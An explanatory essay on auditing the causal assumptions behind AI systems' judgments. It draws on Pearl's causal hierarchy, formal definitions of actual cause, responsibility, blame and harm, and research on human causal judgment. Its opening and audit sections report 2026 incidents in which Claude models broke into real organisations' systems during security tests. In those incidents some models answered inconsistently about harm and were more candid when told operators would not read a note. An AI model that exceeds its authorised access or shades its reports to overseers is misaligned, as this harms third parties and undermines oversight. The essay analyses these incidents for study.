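# Auditing the causal assumptions behind the judgments of AI systems

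## What are causal assumptions, and what would it mean to audit them?

A causal assumption is something a person or machine takes for granted about what causes what, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, that a price cut will raise sales, or that pressing a certain button does nothing. AI systems rely on such assumptions whenever they predict the result of an action, recommend one, or assign blame for an outcome. Usually nobody has written these assumptions down, so auditing them means identifying them and then testing them. The methods come from the mathematics of causation, experiments on language models' answers, and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks.

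A case from 2026 shows why causal assumptions are worth auditing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that several of them had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The prompts told each model that it was in an exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents and attributed them mostly to operational failure, saying that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation.

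In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Only two of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model, had reasoned that the internet around them was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but assumed the machines it broke into were part of the exercise.

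The simulation belief is the causal assumption that nothing the model does can affect anyone outside the exercise. If that were true, breaking into a company's system would harm nobody, but it was false. Whether the assumption was also the reason for what the models did is harder to determine, and Anthropic now regrets having made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". To do better, an investigator first needs a precise way to write down causal claims.

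### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the notation that much of this research uses. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows Pearl in building a structural causal model from four parts: background variables *U*, whose values come from outside the model; a probability distribution over them; the variables *V* that the model explains; and a rule for each variable in *V* that computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables that affect it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. The graph contains less information than the model because it shows which variables each rule uses but not the rule itself.

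An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the rule for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves all the other rules unchanged. *X* then no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, so any change that follows elsewhere is caused by *X*.

The difference between doing and merely observing can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a disease to which a quarter of the population has a natural resistance. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure; nobody else does. Doctors give a certain drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. For 10,000 patients the records come out like this:

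| | Resistant | Not resistant | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2,150 (all survive) | 750 (none survive) | 2,150 of 2,900 (74%) |
| Untreated | 350 (245 survive) | 6,750 (2,025 survive) | 2,270 of 7,100 (32%) |

Someone who only reads the records will think the drug saves lives. But if everybody got it, the 2,500 resistant patients would survive and the other 7,500 would die, so survival would be 25%. If nobody got it, 4,000 would survive, or 40%. In symbols, P(survive | drug) is 0.74, while P(survive | do(drug)) is 0.25. Under the doctors' current practice 4,420 patients survive, more than under either blanket policy, because high blood pressure is a good sign of resistance. But prescribing by blood pressure also means that the drug goes mainly to people who were more likely to survive anyway, which makes the raw comparison misleading.

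We can also ask whether the drug would have saved the 4,830 patients who went untreated and died. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in particular cases had something been different. To find it, we keep each patient's background facts as they were, replace the rule for the drug with "treated", and run the model again. Only the 105 resistant patients in the group would have lived, about 2%. No trial could measure that figure directly, because patients who have died untreated can no longer be given the drug.

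### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the drug example contains one of each. Association, or seeing, concerns P(*y* | *x*), the probability that *Y* is *y* among cases where *X* happens to be *x*. Intervention, or doing, concerns P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability that *Y* would be *y* if *X* were set to *x*. Counterfactuals concern P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *Y* would have been *y* had *X* been *x*, given that *X* was actually *x*′ and *Y* was actually *y*′.

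Going down the levels is easy. Complete knowledge of the counterfactuals fixes the results of all interventions, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) formalizes an observation as an intervention that changes nothing. Inferring a higher level from a lower one is harder, and a toy case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows why.

In two imaginary worlds, a pair of fair coins determines what happens to each patient. In world A, the first coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In world B, patients get the treatment if their coins match and go untreated if they differ. They recover if the first coin is heads, and treated patients also recover if the first is tails and the second is heads. That last rule normally never applies, because patients with those coins go untreated. The records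 from A and B therefore look identical, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. Yet if a health service treated everybody, half would recover in A and three quarters in B.

A randomised trial would tell these two worlds apart, and would still leave counterfactuals open. Say a trial finds that half the patients recover with some treatment and half recover without it. Perhaps the treatment has no effect on anyone. Or perhaps half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Consider one patient who took the treatment and died. On the first story that patient would have died anyway; on the second the treatment was fatal. The trial fits both stories equally well, and anyone who has to assign blame for the death needs to know which is true. (Formal definitions of harm and responsibility lean heavily on comparisons of this sort.)

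Such cases are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved, in what they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that if someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability would be zero that the facts at one level settled everything at the level above. Exceptions require a special arrangement, such as *Y* simply copying *X*, in which case experiments do settle the counterfactuals.

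The theorem shows that causal inference needs something besides data, and the work that presents it says explicitly that such inference is still possible. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as requiring assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical association. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine with three inputs: a question, data, and a model that encodes assumptions, often as a causal diagram. The engine determines whether the assumptions and data together are enough to answer the question.

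In the drug example, the estimated effects depend on what the analyst assumes about how doctors choose treatment. Suppose the analyst assumes that, apart from chance, doctors choose on blood pressure alone. The analyst can then compare treated with untreated patients within each blood-pressure group and weight the groups by their size. This recovers the true effects, 25% and 40%, from the same records that seemed to show 74% and 32%. If the assumption were false, the same arithmetic could give a wrong answer, and the analyst could not detect the error from the records. An AI system that turns records into advice has also made some assumption of this kind, whether or not anyone chose it. The theorem does not show that language models lack causal knowledge, because their training text includes reports of trials and arguments about what would have happened, as well as plain description.

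### Models inside a system and models that merely fit it

Researchers often say that an AI system's assumptions about its surroundings make up its world model, meaning what it has learned about how its environment works. The term is used loosely. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, use it to mean a predictor of what will follow from a given action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) counts language models as "implicit" world models because they learn about the world by predicting text, with no explicit notion of action in the training objective.

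An implicit causal model, as the term is used here, is the causal model that would account for a system's answers or actions, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description predicts what bears do rather well, and we can use it without finding the belief in the bear's brain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses this example and treats AI systems the same way. It attributes a structural causal model to a system because the model matches what the system does, and it defines the system's beliefs as probabilities computed from that model. It makes no claim about how the system works inside.

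Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require more than accurate predictions. They point out that a programmer could write a lookup table that gives the next position for every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses. Its predictions would be perfect, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a meaningful description of the world from the network's internal activations. The model counts as learned only if no function of the same simple kind can recover that description directly from the input. Otherwise the network may only have passed along information that was already in the input.

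Even this falls short of a causal model. A robot vacuum cleaner might represent its position on a floor plan without representing what would move it. Li and colleagues deliberately set aside the effects of actions, and they regard a causal model as a very strong sense of "world model".

Whether a system actually contains a causal model matters little for predicting its behavior in familiar conditions. It matters once conditions change, because a lookup table has no output for a sequence that is not in the table. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, in a certain class of tasks, an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. "Learned" here means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The theorem does not show where the agent stores the model or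 in what form.

### The network as a mechanism

"The causal model of a network" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The first is a model of the network itself, which is a causal system. Its variables are inputs, activations and outputs, its rules are the arithmetic that connects them, and a researcher can set any of these variables by hand. The second is the set of claims the network may have learned about causes in the world, such as how a drug affects patients.

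Suppose an engineer trains a network on the drug records to predict survival from treatment alone. Changing the input from "untreated" to "treated" raises the network's output from 0.32 to 0.74. This experiment correctly shows that the input causally affects the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug improves survival. Giving everyone the drug lowers survival from 0.40 to 0.25.

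The two kinds of model also differ in what a researcher can test. Anyone with access to the network can change a single activation and rerun the computation on the same input, with the same random draws. Researchers can therefore test counterfactuals about the network directly, which is impossible for counterfactuals about patients who have died.

An experiment on the mechanism can sometimes reveal something about what the network has learned. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they edited it, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even when the new position was outside the training data. Richens and Everitt liken this to a causal model, but the comparison is only partly justified. The edit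 shows that the network represents the board and uses that representation to make its predictions, which is a fact about the network's own workings. Further tests would have to establish whether the network has also learned how one move changes what is possible later.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether a system's causal answers are coherent, meaning that one structural causal model could produce them all, whether they are correct about the world, and whether the system's judgments depend on them. The 2026 incidents are relevant to all three questions, and the answers differ from one question to another.

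A system's answers are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Suppose a system says that 25% of patients would survive if everyone took a drug and 40% would survive if nobody did, but also that the drug would leave no patient worse off. No structural causal model yields all three answers. Claude Mythos 5 was inconsistent in a less clear-cut way. When investigators paused a record of the incident and asked about harm, the model sometimes conceded a small chance that its actions were affecting real systems. When they then asked why it was continuing, in 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back what it was doing. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic concluded that at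 least one of the contradictory answers could not be an honest report of what the model believed.

A set of answers can be coherent but false, as was the idea that the machines were part of a sealed simulation. To check correctness, an auditor needs independent knowledge of the facts, for example from a trial, a known mechanism or a record of what happened. Bellot and colleagues call a system "grounded" in an environment when the effects it expects from each of its possible decisions match the real ones. Mythos 5 was not grounded in this sense, and a lack of evidence does not explain why. When investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

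Anthropic's July account did not address whether the models' judgments depended on their assumptions. The natural test is to change the assumption and see whether the judgment changes too, and Anthropic later did this by editing the records and letting the models continue from the edited point. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real target just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. So over most of the range of evidence, the model's stated belief had little effect on whether it went ahead. A flat statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

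The research model, by contrast, had broken off its attack when it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. It always stopped when investigators began its reasoning with an assertion that the situation was real, and never stopped when the assertion was that the internet was simulated. For Opus 4.7, extra proof that the target was a real business barely changed the rate of action, at 67% against 69%. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything. Its conduct depended on an assumption about permission, so an auditor who had tested only the simulation belief would have learned little about why Opus 4.7 acted as it did.

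Auditors can use three kinds of evidence: the system's behaviour, especially how it changes when someone alters the system's situation; its answers to questions about causes, interventions and counterfactuals; and its internal states, the network activations that researchers can read and edit. Anthropic used all three. It put most trust in the models' written reasoning and answers because researchers have the most experience interpreting these, even though both depend on the model knowing why it acted and saying so honestly. The internal evidence was suggestive at best. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language showed signs of the opposite. The tool's output is sometimes false, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive on its own.

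## Which causal facts do judgments of harm and responsibility depend on?

Auditors need to know which causal assumptions could matter to a judgment before they can test whether it depends on them. Anyone who says that a person caused a loss, is responsible for it or did harm makes at least one claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to identify exactly which claims, mostly using short stories in which a simple rule gives the wrong answer.

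Under the simple rule, called the but-for test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, where courts decide who must pay for an injury. Applying the test requires working out a single counterfactual, in the same way as the one about the patients who died untreated.

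### Two causes, each of them enough

Halpern uses a forest fire to show how the but-for test fails. An arsonist drops a lit match, lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn the forest. Let *MD* be 1 if the arsonist's match drops, *L* be 1 if lightning strikes, and *FF* be 1 if the forest burns. The rule for the fire is *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*). Removing only the match or only the lightning leaves *FF* at 1, so neither passes the test, and the arsonist goes free only because lightning also struck. If the wood were so wet that a fire needed both, the rule would be *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*), and both would pass.

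The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) argue in *Causation* that such cases are not rare, and distinguish two kinds. In duplicative causation, for example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, and both are causes. In preemptive causation, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, and only the early fire is a cause. In both examples, the but-for test counts neither fire as a cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

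A common repair to the necessity test is to describe the injury in more detail. If the injury is that the house burned down "by two fires", then each fire was necessary for that exact event. Wright and Puppe object that nobody could write this description without already knowing that both fires contributed. The same method would make anything a cause, because if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury so described.

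The NESS test instead defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that he built on a nearly identical test by Hart and Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In the forest, the match, the dry wood and the oxygen form such a set. Dry wood and oxygen alone do not start a fire, so the match is a cause. The lightning is also a cause, because it forms such a set with the dry wood and the oxygen, without the match.

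The test also correctly implies that the fire that arrives too late is not a cause. A sufficient set containing that fire would have to include the house still standing when the fire arrived, but the house had already been destroyed.

Critics have focused on the word "sufficient". Halpern complains that definitions in plain English leave too much room for interpretation. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes the NESS test as intuitive but seriously flawed, and rebuilds it with causal models. Wright and Puppe regard what-if questions as a distraction from how an outcome actually came about, but they also hold that answering such questions requires causal laws. The disagreement therefore matters less to an auditor than it might seem. On either approach, the judge needs to know the rules by which conditions produce the outcome, and an error in those rules can make the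 verdict wrong.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl start from a structural causal model and a set of background facts. Within that model, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, which Halpern works through for the lightning:

1. The event and the outcome both happened. Lightning struck and the forest burned.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a hypothetical setting of other variables, that reveals the outcome's dependence on the event. Here the contingency is that the arsonist drops no match.
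   - (a) With the contingency in place and the event removed, the outcome does not occur. With no match and no lightning, there is no fire.
   - (b) With the contingency in place and the event left alone, the outcome does occur. It must still occur if we apply only part of the contingency, or return variables on the path from event to outcome to their actual values. With lightning and no match, the forest burns.
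3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" fails, because the match is enough by itself.

So the lightning is a cause of the fire, and by the same argument so is the match.

Condition 2(b) separates real causes from preempted ones. In a stock example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, it has the same form as the forest fire model, and both throws count as causes. A better model adds a variable for whether each rock hits, with the rule that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. If Suzy does not throw, the bottle depends on Billy's throw, which satisfies 2(a). But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we set that variable back to its actual value while Suzy still does not throw, the bottle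 stays whole even though Billy throws, so 2(b) fails and Billy's throw is not a cause.

Billy's status changed because someone added detail to the model, and Halpern accepts this. On this definition, an event is a cause only relative to a model. People who disagree about a cause often disagree about the model, and Halpern thinks the model is the right thing to argue about.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a modified version of the definition, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the lightning alone is not a cause of the forest fire, because the match was also dropped and would have burned the forest anyway. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each alone is only part of it.

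*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to automated decisions. An imaginary bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man, because it would have checked her score, or if her credit had been good, because it would not have looked. By the but-for test, then, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

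SHAP, a popular tool for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction, tends to divide the responsibility about equally between gender and credit. The exact definition of actual cause is slow to apply because a program must search through combinations of variables to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling and return a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause.

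### Responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all-or-nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close an act came to being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), or 0 if the act was not a cause.

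Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six majority voters is decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five losing voters have 0. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since six people can each have a degree of 1. In the forest example, the match and the lightning each have a degree of 1/2 if either was enough to start the fire, and 1 if the fire needed both.

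The degree of responsibility can depend on modelling choices that nobody would consider facts about the case. In the three-variable model of the rocks, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive only if we suppose that Billy does not throw. In the five-variable model it is 1, because her throw is decisive if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and this requires no change to what actually happened. But we must then consider a situation in which Suzy does not throw and Billy, who never misses, misses. Chockler and Halpern note that a modeller might rule this situation out as unreasonable, which would return Suzy's degree of responsibility to 1/2.

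People's judgments partly follow the same pattern. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, showed participants political committees voting on a policy. They asked one group how important and how surprising a member's vote was, and these answers accurately predicted how much responsibility another group assigned. When the questions were moral, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of wrongdoing. A vote against one's own party reveals something about the voter that counting the votes needed to change the result doesn't capture.

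Blame brings in what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ P(*s*) × (degree of responsibility in *s*)

Each situation *s* combines a causal model with a set of background facts, so the agent may be unsure about both the facts and how the world works. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

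The degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use to assess it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's actual beliefs is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was in the literature, so the doctor should have known of it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so. Legal theories differ on which beliefs to use, and some use the agent's beliefs after the event.

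The same choice arises for Claude Mythos 5 in the 2026 security incidents. If the model truly gave no weight to the possibility that its target was real, its degree of blame would be zero relative to its own beliefs. But it would be high relative to the beliefs its evidence supported, because fresh copies of the model judged that most of that evidence came from real systems.

### Two accounts of harm

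Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave the agent's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, although both matter morally. They regard President Truman as partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but think that judging whether the bombing was wrong requires considering what else he could have done. Definitions of harm do include a comparison with a baseline, and the two main formal accounts disagree about what that baseline should be.

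The counterfactual account compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under another action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a stated default action, such as giving no treatment, as the alternative. If *U* is how well off the person is and *U*\* is how well off they would have been under the default, the harm is the expected value of max(0, *U*\* − *U*), given everything known about the case. The benefit is the expected value of max(0, *U* − *U*\*), given the same information.

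Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In their model, the treatments work equally well on patients who would have survived anyway and on those who would not. Out of 100 patients, we would then expect:

| | 50 who would survive untreated | 50 who would die untreated | Survivors |
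|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 survive | 30 survive, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 survive, 10 die | 40 survive, 10 die | 80 |

With either treatment, 80 patients survive, so a system that maximises survival has no reason to prefer one. But treatment 2 kills 10 people who would have lived without it, which gives it an expected harm of 0.1, while treatment 1 harms nobody. The survival totals match because treatment 2 benefits 40 patients and treatment 1 benefits only 30. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

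The figure of 0.1 depends on a causal assumption that survival statistics cannot confirm. If treatment 2 killed only patients who were going to die anyway, its harm would be 0; if it killed only patients who would have lived, its harm would be 0.2. In both cases, 80 out of 100 patients would survive. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) addresses the same problem in systems that give a human expert a shortlist of answers. Such a system does harm when it causes an expert who would have been right alone to answer wrongly. To estimate how often this happens, the paper assumes that removing wrong answers from a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. No experiment can verify this counterfactual assumption. A weaker assumption about average success is testable, but it yields only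 upper and lower bounds on the harm.

Once we can quantify harm, we can make a system avoid it by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected benefit to the user. Richens and colleagues tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole built from trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%. Researchers can also compute the expected harm under a system's own implicit causal model, and can sometimes infer bounds on that harm from the system's behaviour.

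Beckers and colleagues defend a causal account instead. On their definition, an act harms someone if the person ends up below a default level of well-being and the act, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one. They use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of "cause" because preemption also arises in cases of harm. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Comparing outcomes with and without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. On the causal account, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended definition that traces effects along particular causal paths, but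 Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom in choosing the paths.

The default level determines whether an omission counts as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides against it. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed Robin, who had no reason to expect them. If Batman doesn't tip a waiter, the causal structure is the same, but many people in the United States would call it harm because waiters there depend on tips. Beckers and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to the default, and Richens and colleagues treat such cases in much the same way.

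The two accounts disagree about a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the obvious default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, which the doctor did, so comparing the doctor's action with the default shows no harm. Using a default level of well-being avoids this problem, because the patient can fall below that level whatever the doctor did.

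Richens and colleagues reply in general terms that the causal account leads to counterintuitive judgments of its own, including judging harmless actions to be harmful, and that it is unworkable except in simple models. For example, it cannot handle their drug-dose model, in which dose and outcome vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues expect that the models people need to judge harm will usually be small enough to check every possibility.

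The allergy case is less damaging to the counterfactual account than it looks. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard practice as the default for negligence. The medicine harmed the patient compared with a placebo, but the doctor's decision did not harm the patient compared with standard practice. Both verdicts seem right, and a judge who reports only "harm" or "no harm" has not told us which default was used.

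### How people choose a cause

Human judgments of causation also depend on whether someone broke a rule, which none of these comparisons includes. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is on the horse. Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. When asked, people tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break. Yet the horse would have held if either child had been absent, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and they differ only in that Billy broke a rule.

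Rule-breaking is one of several influences. To compare language models with people, Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causation from 20 psychology papers and labelled them for six factors, including whether the agent knew what was happening, whether the agent acted or failed to act, and when each event occurred. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story. People were nearly evenly split on 46 of the stories, so there is often no single human verdict for a model to match.

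A rule can change what people judge to be the cause even when the events stay the same. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a story in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles Lauren, who steps in his way. People overwhelmingly choose the cat as the cause of the collision, but they overwhelmingly choose Mark if a rule forbids rollerblading on the path. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports four experiments, using videos, in which people also favoured the rule-breaking factor as the cause of something that had not happened yet.

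One explanation is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and rules affect which alternatives come to mind. According to research reviewed in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), people who imagine a different ending tend to change what was exceptional rather than what was routine, so they imagine Billy staying off the horse rather than Suzy getting down. Güver and Kneer attribute to Icard and colleagues a more exact version of this idea, in which people judge an abnormal factor by whether it was necessary for the outcome and a normal factor by whether it was sufficient by itself. Billy counts as a cause because the horse would not have broken without him, but Suzy does not, because her weight alone would not have broken it.

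The same idea helps explain which omissions we judge to be causes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick patient. Any of them could have cured the patient, so by the but-for test all 100 failures to treat are causes of the patient staying sick. But it would be normal for the doctor assigned to the patient to give treatment, and abnormal for any of the other 99 to do so. If we count only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened, the assigned doctor's failure is the only cause among the 100.

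Other psychologists think the effect comes from the word "cause". People who say that Mark caused the collision may simply mean that he is accountable for it, or the everyday concept of a cause may be partly moral. Güver and Kneer suspect a bias, in which people who want to blame a rule-breaker exaggerate the rule-breaker's causal role to justify the blame. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, they tested rules with no bearing on the accident, such as a ban on rollerblading in a grey shirt. Participants still saw an agent who broke one of these rules as more of a cause. The simulation theory has trouble explaining this result, because a change of shirt would not have prevented the collision. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that participants may still have taken "cause" to mean "accountable".

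### One causal graph, two verdicts

Suppose two judges of the merry-go-round case both believe that the horse breaks if and only if both children are on it. They have the same causal graph and the same rule for when it breaks, so they agree about every intervention and counterfactual. Yet one calls both children causes of the damage, while the other names only Billy, because he broke the rules. Both judges are coherent, and no further fact about the horse or the children's weight would resolve their disagreement.

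Two judges can also agree on the verdict but disagree about how the horse works. A judge who wrongly believed that Billy was heavy enough to break the horse alone might name only Billy, as the rule-minded judge does. But if Suzy had got down before Billy climbed up, this judge would expect the horse to break, while the rule-minded judge would expect it to hold.

An audit of such a judgment must therefore separate causal assumptions from norms. Norms here are everything the causal model leaves open: the rules people should follow, the default against which to measure harm, the beliefs by which to assess blame, and the alternatives worth considering. To find the causal assumptions, an auditor can ask what would happen under particular interventions and avoid the word "cause", which the judge may take to mean "accountable". To find the norms, the auditor can change the rules of the story but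 not its mechanism, for instance by allowing Billy on the horse and forbidding Suzy. If the verdict moves from Billy to Suzy while the answers about interventions stay the same, the verdict depends on the rule. If those answers also change, the judge has let a fact about permission alter beliefs about what breaks a horse.

Real disputes often mix causal questions with questions about norms. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It will hit the obstacle in 8 seconds, but its design assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers two options, the fence or a worse crash. On the causal account, with being unhurt as the default, the car then harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative would have been worse. Bob replies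 that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If so, the car did strictly harm him. Tests in a driving simulator could help show whether Bob could have avoided the crash, but not whether the manufacturer should have given him the chance, which is a question about norms.

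## Does a system that performs well have to have learned a causal model?

Many devices work well without any causal assumptions, so an auditor who looks for them in a system is presupposing that it has some. A thermostat keeps a room warm by switching on a heater when the temperature drops, and it needs no account of how heating works. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, the room gets colder, and the air conditioner stays on. The thermostat worked only because it was connected to a heater. A controller that kept the room comfortable however someone rewired the equipment would have to keep track of what each part did.

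Researchers have tried for decades to turn this intuition into a theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this response could be trivial. Yet people often cite the result as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt proved a stronger and more precise theorem in 2024.

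### Low regret under intervention

Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves on average and what the best possible policy would achieve. If the best policy would cure 60% of patients and the agent cures 57%, its regret is 0.03.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing it at one value, shifting it by a set amount or, for a yes-or-no variable, flipping it. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one intervention applies with some probability and another otherwise, and interventions that hide some of what the agent normally observes.

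Suppose an agent's regret never exceeds δ under any of these. For almost all tasks of a certain kind, someone who knows what the agent would choose in each case can then construct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model consists of a causal graph and, for each variable *V*, the probability of each value *v* given the direct causes of *V*. If P is the true probability and P′ the reconstructed one, then

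|P′(*v* | direct causes) − P(*v* | direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The choices of an agent with no regret at all therefore determine the exact graph and the exact probabilities for everything that affects its score. If there is some regret, the reconstructed graph may lack arrows for effects that are weak compared with δ, but every arrow in it is real.

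Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out a low-regret policy for each intervention, and its regret grows linearly with the errors in the model. In this setting, then, being robust to interventions is equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The treatment cures certain diseases and has side effects, so symptoms no longer indicate quite what they used to. A doctor or medical AI that can sort these patients by risk without any trial and error must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases are related to their symptoms.

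### Finding where the agent switches

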